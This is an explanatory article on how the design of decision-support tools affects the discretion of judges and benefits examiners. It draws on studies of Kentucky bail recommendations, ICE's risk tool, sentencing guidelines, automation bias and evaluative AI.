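# Recommendations or evidence: how the design of decision-support tools affects adjudicators' discretion

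## What can a decision-support tool put in front of an adjudicator?

Decision-support tools are computer programs that give information or advice to adjudicators, the officials who apply legal rules to individual cases and decide them. Adjudicators include judges, tribunal members, asylum caseworkers and benefits examiners. Every US state uses at least one algorithm in its criminal justice system (Albright, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, 2025). Benefits agencies use software to search medical files, reorder queues of claims and check draft decisions.

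Some decision-support tools recommend an outcome, such as "release" or "deny". This is a bottom-line recommendation, and a decision that departs from it is an override. Evidence-surfacing tools show the adjudicator sources, facts, questions or possible errors without recommending an outcome. The adjudicator signs the decision either way, but people disagree about how much of the deciding the adjudicator still does. Supporters of evidence-surfacing tools argue that someone who has the evidence but no suggested answer must still work out the answer.

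### Where discretion enters a case

An adjudicator finds the facts, applies a rule to them and gives reasons. The US Social Security disability programme, the largest adjudication system in the country, shows how much work that can be. It paid over $200 billion to 18 million people in fiscal year 2020, according to Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, and a successful claimant typically receives about $270,000 over a lifetime, plus health cover. Officials test each claim in five steps:

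1. Is the claimant already doing substantial paid work? If so, the claim fails.
2. Does the claimant have a severe physical or mental impairment that will last long enough? If not, the claim fails.
3. Is the impairment as severe as one of roughly 200 that the agency lists? If so, the claimant is disabled.
4. Can the claimant still do his or her past work? If so, the claim fails.
5. Can the claimant do any other work that exists in significant numbers, given age, education, work experience and "residual functional capacity" (what the person can still do despite the impairment)? If not, the claimant is disabled.

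A state agency makes the first determination. A claimant who loses can ask for reconsideration, then a hearing before one of roughly 1,500 administrative law judges, and then review by the Appeals Council.

Many of the policies behind these mechanical-looking steps are open to interpretation, as Glaze and colleagues point out, and so is the medical evidence. This leaves room for discretion, meaning the adjudicator's legal power and practical ability to weigh a case and reach a different outcome from the one suggested. An examiner chooses which evidence to seek, for instance whether to write to one more clinic, and decides whom to believe when a claimant and a doctor disagree. She weighs the evidence she has and decides how much she needs to approve the claim (her evidence threshold). Then she chooses the outcome, though the law sometimes leaves her little choice by then. Social Security's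 Medical-Vocational Guidelines, or "Grid Rules", direct a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled" once the examiner has settled the claimant's capacity, age, education and work history. In those cases nearly all the discretion lies in the earlier finding about capacity.

The words "practical ability" matter in that definition because an examiner who may lawfully reject a tool's suggestion has no discretion in practice if they have no time to open the file. Heavy caseloads lead adjudicators to take shortcuts, which usually produce an acceptable result but occasionally a wrong one.

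Software can add errors of its own. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's wrong output, which is an error of commission, or to miss what the tool did not raise, which is an error of omission. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives examples of both from a simulated flying task. Eighty students watched gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed a response. To test for errors of omission, the task included six events in which a gauge entered its red zone but the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for those without it. In six other events, the aid prompted an action that the gauges contradicted. Students made an error of commission by following the prompt in 3.92 of these on average, although they had been told that the gauges were always right and the aid could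 be wrong. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events, about 89 compared with about 84 for the others.

The participants were undergraduates using a joystick, so we can infer little about judges from their error rates. But adjudicators could easily make the same two errors. An examiner can overlook a scan because a summary left it out, or deny a claim because the screen showed "deny" even though the file supported the claim.

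### One claim, seven outputs

An invented claim helps show what each kind of output leaves to the examiner. Thomas Hale is 52. He finished high school and spent twenty years packing boxes in a warehouse, unskilled work with loads of up to 50 pounds, until a disc in his lower back gave way. His file runs to 640 pages. His own doctor writes that he can stand for at most two hours in a working day, while a doctor who examined him once for the agency says six. Both agree that he can no longer lift the boxes. He had no treatment for seven months and says this was because he had lost his health insurance. On Saturdays he helps out in his brother's shop.

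The examiner has reached step five, and Hale's claim now depends on which doctor she believes. Under the Grid Rules, a man of his age, education and work experience is disabled if he can do only sedentary work, but not if he can do light work, which generally requires standing or walking for about six hours a day.

The least directive tool retrieves documents. An adjudicator types "standing" and gets nine passages from the file, each with a page number that opens the original. She still has to notice any disagreement between doctors, ask why they disagree, and decide whether nine passages are enough. Social Security has a tool roughly like this, called IMAGEN. According to *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)*, published by ACT-IAC, an association of government and industry technologists, the software analyses the clinical text in health records so that adjudicators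 can find relevant content more easily. It also organises medical visits, reports and lab results for them to view. The agency plans to enhance it with federal modernisation money, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*.

A summary goes further, because it replaces pages with sentences. Hale's examiner might read: "Treating doctor limits standing to two hours. Agency doctor found normal gait and estimates six hours. No treatment March to October; claimant reports loss of insurance." She still chooses between the doctors' opinions, but the software has already made a first selection of the facts that matter, and she can't tell what it left out unless she opens the file.

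A tool can also suggest questions, such as "Has the claimant documented the loss of his insurance?" The examiner can ask him, look for the answer herself or move on. The question directs her attention but leaves the answer open. In the mid-2000s, Social Security built a questionnaire called eCAT that led state examiners through the agency's policy one question at a time. Its questions followed the agency's rules. A newer tool could also generate questions from gaps in a claimant's file.

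A quality flag is an alert that a draft or issued decision may contain a particular error or omission. A flag on a draft appears after the examiner has formed a view and begun to write. Suppose her draft accepts the opinion of Hale's own doctor, finds him fit only for sedentary work, and then denies the claim under a rule for people aged 45 to 49. The flag might read, "Cited rule may not match date of birth." Social Security's Insight software makes roughly 30 checks, including some of this kind, and prescribes no remedy. The examiner decides what to do about the flag, but in this example correcting the error turns the denial into an award, even though the flag names no outcome.

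A risk score predicts a future event, such as a missed court date. In benefits work, the nearest equivalent predicts the agency's own decision, and Hale's examiner might see "Probability of award: 38%". She still has every choice she had before, including how to interpret the number. Unlike a bail score, which predicts the defendant's behavior, this score reflects officials' past decisions, so "38%" means that most claims like this one were denied. That makes it closer to advice than a bail score is, and it carries forward any mistakes in the earlier denials.

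Social Security has mostly used such scores to sort cases. Its Quick Disability Determinations process scores new applications with a model built on data from millions of earlier ones, and prioritises those where an award is highly likely and the medical evidence is easy to get (Social Security Administration, 2024). Glaze and colleagues describe another model, for claims waiting for a hearing, that estimated the probability of an award. It overpredicted awards, marking 10 per cent of cases as likely awards when the average rate of fully favourable decisions was 2.5 to 3 per cent. Staff used it to move likely awards up the queue but did not show the probabilities to adjudicators, for fear of prejudicing the outcome.

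For a bottom-line recommendation, the screen shows "Recommended determination: deny", which the examiner can accept or override. She may first work through all the earlier choices herself, but she can also finish the case without making any of them.

A draft decision gives the adjudicator reasons as well as an outcome. Hale's examiner opens a finished document with a finding at each step, a paragraph on why the agency doctor is more persuasive, and a button to approve it. She may rewrite any of it, but if she approves it unchanged, the software has found the facts, applied the rule and given the reasons. The software's influence depends largely on when it produces the draft. In Social Security's hearing offices, a judge has traditionally written instructions on the content of the decision, a staff writer has drafted it, and the judge has reviewed the draft. Software that replaces the staff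 writer works from a choice the judge has already made, but if it drafts straight from the file, it makes the choice itself and the judge sees the outcome and its justification together.

### Two schemes for sorting the outputs

Researchers have proposed more general scales. Albright describes four settings, from least to most reliant on algorithms: the human gets no algorithmic information; the human gets a prediction; the human gets a prediction and a recommendation; an algorithm-based rule determines the result. People tend to blur these distinctions by using the single word "algorithm". The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in the US Congress, uses one definition for any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making".

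She focuses on the difference between the two middle settings. In her account, a recommendation comes from a normative mapping of predictions to actions, and the same prediction is consistent with many recommendations. Hale's 38 per cent could go with "deny", "order another examination" or even "award", depending on how the agency weighs paying someone who does not qualify against refusing someone who does. Data on past claims cannot determine that weighting. She also finds that, in Kentucky, recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, apart from any effect of the risk predictions.

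Her spectrum has no obvious place for a tool that makes no prediction. Search results, summaries, suggested questions and quality flags would all have to go in the first setting, along with having no software at all, or in the second. At the other end, "binding rule" can suggest that the adjudicator has no discretion, when the discretion has only moved to the findings of fact. The Grid Rules bind Hale's examiner completely, but she still decides how long he can stand, and that finding decides his claim.

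The older scheme comes from engineering. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sought an objective basis for deciding which system functions to automate, and how far. They divide the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system may gather information automatically and leave the decision wholly to a person. The scheme therefore puts tools that surface evidence in a different category from tools that suggest a decision, such as a denial, and distinguishes both from tools that also send the denial letter.

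| Output | Stage in Parasuraman and colleagues | Setting in Albright |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | Acquiring information | No clear place |
| Summary | Analysing information | No clear place |
| Suggested question | Acquiring information, through the human | No clear place |
| Quality flag | Analysing information, but about the draft | No clear place |
| Risk score | Analysing information | Prediction only |
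| Recommendation | Selecting a decision | Prediction with recommendation |
| Draft decision | Selecting a decision; no stage for writing reasons | Prediction with recommendation, if the official may change it |
| Automatic award or denial | Acting | Binding rule |

The four stages describe work in a cockpit better than work in a tribunal. An adjudicator has to justify the result to the person it affects, but the scheme has no stage for giving reasons. The stages also run in one direction, whereas an examiner who finds a gap while writing goes back for more evidence, which is when a quality flag is useful. The scheme also doesn't identify the value judgement that turns a prediction into advice.

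Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers answering a position paper by David Kaber, also question the predictive value of frameworks built on levels of automation, and deny that they offer useful input to the design of highly automated systems. They are writing about engineering practice, but their doubt also applies to decision-support tools for adjudicators. Classifying a tool as "analysing information" identifies the task the software performs but does not predict how the adjudicator using it will behave.

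### When evidence works like advice

A risk score becomes a recommendation when a rule ties it to an action, and that rule can be easy to miss. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain in *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, that a predictive model's raw output is a probability, and somebody has to pick the cut-off that turns it into "high risk" or "low risk". They ask whether a 35 per cent chance of reoffending should count as high, or 20 per cent, and whether violent crimes should have a lower cut-off than others. A lower cut-off identifies more of the people who will reoffend, but it also puts the "high risk" label on more people who would not. They conclude that the choice is normative, not empirical. A judge who reads "high risk" sees only the result of that choice.

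On a plain screen, Hale's score of "38%" is a piece of information. If it is printed in red under a line at 50 marked "likely award", the examiner can tell that the display points toward denial, though the word "deny" appears nowhere. If her office then requires a supervisor's signature for any award below the line, the score is effectively a recommendation. A label of this kind also hides what information the model lacked. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe that judges can take account of facts that no database holds, such as a defendant's remorse, and may pursue aims besides prediction, such as deterrence. (Judges can also be swayed by fatigue or by a defendant's manner, which is not part of a model's data.) A probability leaves some room for these considerations, while a label such as "high risk" sounds like a conclusion.

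Even when a tool hides its score, an adjudicator who knows that likely awards go to the front of the queue could infer from the order of her files which ones scored high.

Summaries raise the same difficulty even when they contain no number. Here is another summary of Hale's file: "Agency doctor found normal gait and estimates six hours' standing. Claimant had no treatment for seven months and helps in his brother's shop." Each statement is true and none mentions an outcome. But the summary omits the treating doctor's evidence and Hale's loss of insurance, and an examiner who reads only this summary can reach only one outcome under the Grid Rules.

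Such omissions occur in practice. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that an official of the US Department of Veterans Affairs testified at a 2026 congressional hearing that an employee, never AI or automation, decides every disability claim. It also cites a finding by the department's inspector general that 8,000 automated pension and fiduciary decisions or letters left out favourable findings and had incomplete summaries of the evidence. These were finished documents from another part of the department's work, so the finding does not contradict the official, but it does show that automated text can leave out evidence on one side. If the same thing happened in a summary written for an examiner, a trained employee would still decide the claim, but would be working from a summary that left out evidence in the claimant's favour.

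Whether a tool names an outcome may therefore be a poor guide to how free an adjudicator is. One examiner might see "deny", distrust it, read all 640 pages of the file and award the benefit, while another might see a tidy paragraph with no advice in it and never open the file. The order from search results to draft decisions ranks outputs by how much of the decision they spell out. How much each output influences adjudicators has to be tested, and ranking them by influence may produce a different order.

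## How does a recommendation change decisions when the information stays the same?

Agencies usually introduce a tool's predictions and recommendations together, so researchers can rarely measure the effect of the recommendations alone. In Kentucky, however, bail judges could already hear each defendant's risk level when a new state law added a recommendation in June 2011. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used this change to estimate the recommendation's effect.

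### Bail by telephone

After police in Kentucky book someone into jail, a pretrial services officer, who works for the courts, interviews the defendant and telephones a judge within 24 hours. The officer describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge sets bail in a few minutes without seeing the defendant. The judge can release the defendant without payment, which Albright calls lenient bail, or require money first. The difference matters most to people who cannot pay. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a 2018 Kentucky case in which a judge set bail at $7,500 and the defendant spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay.

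The risk level came from a checklist, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, which predicted whether a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest. The officer answered 12 yes-or-no questions and added up the points. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, for example, and a past felony conviction added 1. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges heard the level but not the points, so they heard "moderate" for a score of 6 and for a score of 13.

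The new law, Kentucky's House Bill 463, took effect on June 8, 2011. It set a recommendation of release without payment for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and no recommendation for high-risk ones. Officers calculated the risk levels as before. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

Following the recommendation would have meant a large change in practice. About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32 per cent. Albright calculates that matching the judges' existing practice would have meant recommending lenient bail for scores below 4, whereas the legislature recommended it for every score below 14. With a cut-off of 2, the same predictions would have pushed judges toward more money bail instead of less.

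### How Albright isolated the recommendation

Albright's data cover about 131,000 initial bail decisions between March 18, 2011, and June 30, 2013, when the scoring stayed the same. House Bill 463 also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excluded those offences because the mix of cases would otherwise have changed at the same time as the advice.

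Her first design is a difference-in-differences comparison, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a group that was not affected. High-risk defendants are the comparison group because judges received no new advice about them. If something else, such as overcrowded jails, had made judges more lenient that summer, lenient bail should also have become more common for high-risk defendants, but it did not. For low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31 per cent, an increase of roughly 50 per cent.

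The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. It was 14.8 percentage points for defendants with a score of 0, on a base of 60 per cent, and 10.1 points for those with a score of 13, on a base of 18 per cent. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law, although Albright had less than three months of earlier data to check this.

Her second design, which economists call difference-in-discontinuities, uses only defendants near the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is almost as risky as someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the first came with a recommendation of lenient bail. Judges gave lenient bail more often to defendants just below the line, by 12.7 percentage points. The recommendation does not explain that whole gap, because crossing the line also changed the label from "moderate" to "high", and about 60 per cent of defendants just above it had a past felony conviction,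 compared with about 40 per cent just below. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points. Judges gave lenient bail in 16 per cent of cases with a score of 14, so the recommendation appears to have raised lenient bail by about 40 per cent for defendants near the cut-off.

Before the law, the officer and the judge could choose whether to discuss the risk level, but afterwards they had to discuss it. Some judges may therefore have gained both a prediction and a recommendation when the law took effect, which complicates the comparison. The court's data do not record what officers and judges discussed by telephone.

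Albright estimates the size of this problem using the checklist's other boundary, between low and moderate risk. The label changes there too, but the recommendation does not, because neither group of defendants had one before the law and both had the same one after it.

| Boundary | What changes at the boundary after June 2011 | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
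| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | Label only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | Label and recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

If the label had its full effect of 9.9 points once every judge heard it, and an effect of 7.9 points before, then judges had been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases (7.9 divided by 9.9). So most of them already had the information. For the other 20 per cent, some of the apparent effect of the recommendation may really come from hearing the label for the first time. Writing R for the effect of the recommendation and L for the effect of the label at the upper boundary, both in percentage points:

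R = 6.2 − 0.2 × L

L can be at most 8.1 (6.5 divided by 0.8), its value if past felony convictions explained none of the old 6.5-point gap. R is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which gives the estimate of 30 to 40 per cent for marginal cases. Albright gave only the higher figure in the abstract of her November 2024 version.

The range is less exact than it looks. It depends on the assumptions that judges used the levels equally often at both boundaries, and that judges who had not been using them would respond to them like those who had. It also doesn't account for uncertainty in the estimated gaps, and the gaps from before the law are noisy because they are based on so few weeks of data.

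A simpler check, which avoids this arithmetic, uses only misdemeanour cases in which the defendant had a score of 0, meaning no pending case, no convictions and no missed court dates. These made up about 7 per cent of the cases. A judge could tell that these defendants were low risk without the label, yet lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 66 per cent. The comparison group is a weakness, since high-risk defendants may be a poor guide to what would have happened to people with a clean record. Even so, the rise is hard to explain by anything the judges learned about the defendants.

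### Better prediction or shared blame?

Albright sets out two theories of why a recommendation might matter. In one, the recommendation helps the judge predict what the defendant will do. She infers from a recommendation to release that the defendant is low or moderate risk, and adjusts her estimate. But Kentucky's judges could already hear the risk level, and the recommendation followed mechanically from it, so on this theory their decisions should have stayed the same.

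In the other theory, the recommendation changes how much blame the judge gets for a mistake. As McKay explains, everybody can see the mistake if a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out if she jails someone who would have turned up for trial and stayed out of trouble. This gives her a reason to be harsh. A recommendation of release weakens that reason, because some of the blame for a bad release goes to the legislature that recommended it.

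Suppose a judge gives a visible mistake a weight of 10 and jailing a defendant before trial a weight of 3. She counts the 3 every time she jails someone, because she cannot know which of the people she jailed would have behaved. Suppose also that every defendant who gets money bail is too poor to pay it. For a defendant with a 35 per cent risk of misconduct, release has an expected weight of 3.5 (35 per cent of 10). This is more than 3, so she sets money bail. She would release anyone with a risk below 30 per cent.

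Then the legislature recommends release for defendants like this one. The judge expects to share the blame if it goes wrong, so her loss from a visible mistake falls from 10 to 7.5. The expected loss from release is now about 2.6, which is less than 3, so she releases the same defendant. Her cut-off has moved from 30 to 40 per cent (3 divided by 7.5). She still puts his risk at 35 per cent and dislikes needless detention as much as before. The recommendation has lowered her evidence threshold for release, and it changes the outcome only for defendants with a risk between 30 and 40 per cent.

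Albright's model has the same structure but allows for defendants who can pay. The judge requires money when

(cost of detention ÷ cost of misconduct) < (chance of misconduct if released ÷ chance of detention if she sets money bail)

A recommendation of lenient bail reduces the cost of misconduct. This makes the left side of the condition larger, so fewer cases satisfy it. If half of the defendants in the example could pay, the cut-offs would be 15 and 20 per cent, but the recommendation would still move the judge in the same direction.

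A recommendation could also have the opposite effect. If a tool recommends detention and the judge releases the defendant, she may take more blame for a mistake than she would have with no tool. If that raised her penalty for a mistake from 10 to 12, her cut-off would fall to 25 per cent, and she would now jail defendants with a risk between 25 and 30 per cent. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who went on to commit a killing. Critics complained partly that the bail was out of line with the man's risk assessment.

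How far this applies to benefits is less clear. An examiner who awards Thomas Hale's disability claim against a recommendation of "deny" might worry about what an auditor would think. But Hale can appeal a denial, whereas a defendant whom a judge jailed cannot prove that he would have behaved if released. Because wrongful awards and wrongful denials can both come to light, a benefits examiner may have less reason to follow the tool just to avoid blame.

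The Kentucky data are consistent with the blame theory but cannot confirm it, because court records show what judges decided, not why. Other motives would produce the same pattern. The law may have persuaded judges that they had been too ready to jail people. In the example, raising the harm the judge assigns to detention from 3 to 4 also moves the cut-off to 40 per cent, so her decisions would not reveal whether she had changed her values or felt safer. Judges may also have thought they owed the legislature some deference, whatever the public might say about them. Or they may have wanted to save effort, since agreeing with the recommendation required no explanation.

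Even the prediction theory may still hold in a weaker form. The labels rank defendants without giving a probability, so "moderate" could mean a 10 or a 40 per cent risk. A judge who learned that the legislature was willing to release moderate-risk defendants might conclude that they were safer than she had thought. That would be new information, although it would not easily explain the increase for first-time misdemeanour defendants.

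Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. For instance, judges in New York City told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. This shows that judges do use the law to deflect blame, but these judges worked in another state and described themselves as having no choice. The Kentucky study provides much stronger evidence on whether the recommendation changed decisions than on why.

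### A tool that stopped recommending release

Kentucky's recommendation made judges more lenient, while a software change at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had the opposite effect on its officers. ICE officers decide whether to detain or release noncitizens, weighing flight risk and danger much as a bail judge does. They use a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment, which until June 5, 2017, could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. After that date, it could no longer recommend release.

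According to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, the Department of Homeland Security said it had removed the tool's option to recommend release so that ICE would be in line with a presidential order on border security, which called for an end to "catch and release". The department did not claim to have found that noncitizens were riskier than it had thought.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions made just before and just after the change. Releases fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent. The method assumes that nothing else about the officers or the people they arrested changed so abruptly. That seems reasonable, because the order dated from earlier in the year and could not easily explain a sudden drop in June.

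Hausman reports that before the change, officers rejected recommendations of release well over half the time but almost never rejected recommendations of detention. Afterwards, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases, including many in which it would previously have recommended something else. Officers overrode it only slightly more often, although they should have done so much more often if they were weighing each case for themselves. When they did choose release, supervisors were more likely than before to overrule them.

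This result cannot show what a recommendation does when the information stays the same, although it looks like a larger version of the Kentucky result. ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time as its recommendations, so officers were also seeing different predictions. Hausman says he cannot measure how much each change contributed. ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so the tool now recommended a decision in many cases that it would previously have referred to a supervisor.

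Officers are also less independent than judges because they answer to supervisors who can reverse their decisions. A written order to detain more people might have had much the same effect as the software, though it would have been recognisable as an instruction. Hausman describes the change as a policy that ICE carried out through its tool, and he suggests that agencies should make such changes openly.

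### When the recommendation is a mistake

Sentencing guidelines are an older kind of recommendation. They suggest a sentence for each case, and researchers have struggled to tell whether judges follow them or already agree with them. If the guidelines recommend a long sentence for armed robbery and the judge also thinks the crime deserves one, a long sentence does not show that the guidelines had any influence.

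Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it by using arithmetic errors in calculating recommended sentences. For example, two defendants might have the same record and have committed the same crime. The guidelines recommend three years for each, but someone adds up the second defendant's points incorrectly and the judge sees a recommendation of five. The judge learns nothing about the defendant from the error, so if the second defendant gets a longer sentence, the recommendation itself must have made the difference. This method works only if the errors are accidental. If court staff adjusted their sums to match the sentence they expected, the recommended and actual sentences would be correlated even if the judge had ignored the recommendation.

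The errors affected sentences, but not for every kind of crime. Bushway and colleagues found no evidence that the guidelines directly affected judges' discretion in property cases, and suggest that judges see so many of these cases that they do not rely on the mistaken number. Sentences followed the recommendations, right or wrong, more closely for crimes that were less common and more complicated to sentence. There was also tentative evidence that parole boards later undid some of the remaining influence.

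Blame alone does not easily explain this difference, because a judge in a property case can point to the guidelines just as easily as a judge in a rare and complicated one. The difference suggests that judges rely on a recommendation when they are unsure of the right answer. But blame may still play a part, because a mistake in a property case is less likely to make the news, so the judge may have less need of a recommendation as protection from criticism.

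If the same holds for benefits, a recommendation would probably have little effect on an examiner deciding a back-injury claim after hundreds of others, and more effect when she sees a disease for the first time. She is also least able to notice a wrong recommendation when the disease is new to her.

### Why other studies find smaller effects

Some of the best evidence against a large and lasting effect also comes from Kentucky. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) studied the same law using more than a million criminal cases. She found a significant change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in the number of defendants released before trial. More defendants missed court and more committed crimes while awaiting trial. The changes wore off as judges returned to their old habits.

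The Intercept (2020) reports that, in her study, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, close to Albright's estimate of 15 for low- and moderate-risk cases. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016.

The two researchers roughly agree about what happened at first. Albright's data stop in the middle of 2013, while Stevenson followed the courts for longer. In July 2013, Kentucky replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment, so the decline up to 2016 took place under two tools and may not be a response to either one in particular.

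The blame theory alone does not predict this decline. If a recommendation protected judges from blame in 2011, it should have protected them equally in 2015, unless they had learned that voters and newspapers blamed them anyway. Judges may instead have followed the new rule for a while and then gradually returned to their old habits, which would fit Stevenson's description at least as well.

The gap between bail decisions and actual releases probably arose because some defendants who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. A harsh first decision also does not always keep someone in jail, because when a Kentucky defendant has not paid within 24 hours, the pretrial officer informs the court and the judge can reconsider. Albright counted first decisions, which is the right way to measure a recommendation's influence on a judge but overstates its effect on defendants.

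Judges in Virginia also appeared to use their tool less over time. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied the state's risk scores for people convicted of felonies in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude more generally in their 2026 review that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They give particular weight to the first randomised field trial of such a tool, which Imai, Ben-Michael and their colleagues analysed. Judges saw the Public Safety Assessment in some of the trial's 1,891 cases but not in others. When they saw it, they followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. Measured against reoffending, however, these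 decisions contained about as many errors of each kind as decisions made without it.

The rest of Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's evidence is more mixed than "modest" implies. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues, which found that risk tools were associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). If courts incarcerated 40 per cent of defendants without a tool, that ratio would mean about 30 per cent with one, which is not a trivial difference. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence as weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also warn that their search was not exhaustive, and they cite neither Albright nor Hausman.

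Most of the studies in the review also measure a different effect from the one Albright measured. They compare courts with a tool to courts without one, so any effect combines the prediction with the recommendation, which Albright separated. A tool that barely changes average outcomes could still contain a recommendation that changes some decisions.

Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose a tool causes judges to release ten people they would have jailed and to jail ten they would have released. The release rate stays the same, although twenty people get a different outcome. Something like this happened in Virginia, where the scores lengthened some sentences and shortened others. The effects of Kentucky's recommendation could not cancel out because it only ever favoured lenient bail. It was also far from what judges were already doing, whereas a recommendation that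 matches a judge's usual decision can change little, however much she respects it.

A recommendation can influence judges even when they override it so often that they seem to be ignoring it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, however, treat frequent overrides as a further sign that judges do not rely on these tools too much. On Albright's unadjusted figures, about 18 in every 100 Kentucky defendants with a score of 13 received lenient bail before the law and about 28 after it. That is an increase of more than half, yet judges still overrode the recommendation for the other 72. Across all the low-risk and moderate-risk cases, lenient bail rose from 31 per cent to about 46 per cent, so judges still went against the recommendation more often than they followed it.

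Readers could make the reverse mistake with the 70 per cent figure from the randomised trial and overestimate the tool's influence. Judges would have made many of the same decisions without the tool, so most of that figure may reflect agreement rather than influence.

The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the tools had little or no effect on overall incarceration rates in Kentucky and Virginia, but that individual judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. A statewide average effect near zero is therefore a poor guide to how a tool will affect a particular defendant, whose case may go to a judge who usually follows it or to one who hardly ever does.

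## Do people judge more independently when they see evidence without a recommendation?

Albright's Kentucky study measured the effect of adding a recommendation to information that judges already had. Supporters of evidence-surfacing tools propose removing the recommendation and leaving the evidence, in the hope that people will rely less on the software and catch more of its mistakes. The experiments that test this most directly used pilots, clinicians and members of the public instead of adjudicators.

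### Ice on the wings

This question has long existed in aviation. A status display shows a condition, such as ice on the wings, and leaves the response to the pilot. A command display shows the action the pilot should take, much as a bottom-line recommendation gives an examiner the outcome.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared the two displays in simulated flights. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 approaches on which they ran into icing. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. The researchers made the aid inaccurate on some approaches, and also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when ice began to form and whether the pilots used the autopilot.

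Both displays helped when the information was right. When it was wrong, pilots with a display did worse than pilots with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Removing the command therefore reduced the harm from a faulty aid but did not eliminate it, because a pilot who trusts a false report can reason correctly from it and still respond to the wrong problem.

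Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Their study had only nine pilots in each group, too few to show how much better status displays are. But the result for unfamiliar icing fits what Bushway and colleagues found among judges, who followed mistaken sentencing recommendations more closely for less common crimes.

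By 2014, human-factors researchers had combined 18 experiments on more and less automated systems, including the one on icing. People with more automation generally performed better while the system worked and worse after it failed. The harm seemed most likely once a system went beyond analysing information and began to select actions, roughly the line between a tool that presents evidence and one that recommends a decision. But failure in that analysis meant that the automation broke down completely and the operator had to take over by hand. An adjudicator's faulty tool keeps producing answers, and she may have no sign that anything is wrong.

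Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex settings differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict. This is another reason for caution, and a fair objection to applying the icing results directly to a hearing office, where a judge has weeks instead of seconds and a claimant can appeal.

### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, made a similar case for decision-support software in general. He imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always says what the right decision is, even when unsure, and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest, but never gives you an answer. When Miller described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.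 This is weak evidence for his proposal, since people may like the idea of Prudence and still decide no better with her help.

Miller argues that most decision-support software works as persuasion even when it explains itself, because the explanation supports the recommended option and gives reasons against the others. A user who disagrees gets no help in judging her own answer. Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", lets the user choose an option and see the evidence for and against it, whether or not the software rates that option highly.

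His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The software highlights three likely diagnoses out of seven possible ones, without ranking them. If a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the software shows her that the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then select melanoma and see the evidence for and against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes working software of this kind, which shows positive and negative evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses from an image.

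Miller supports the design by citing Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Evaluative AI should make that last step easier, because the software supplies evidence against the user's conclusion.

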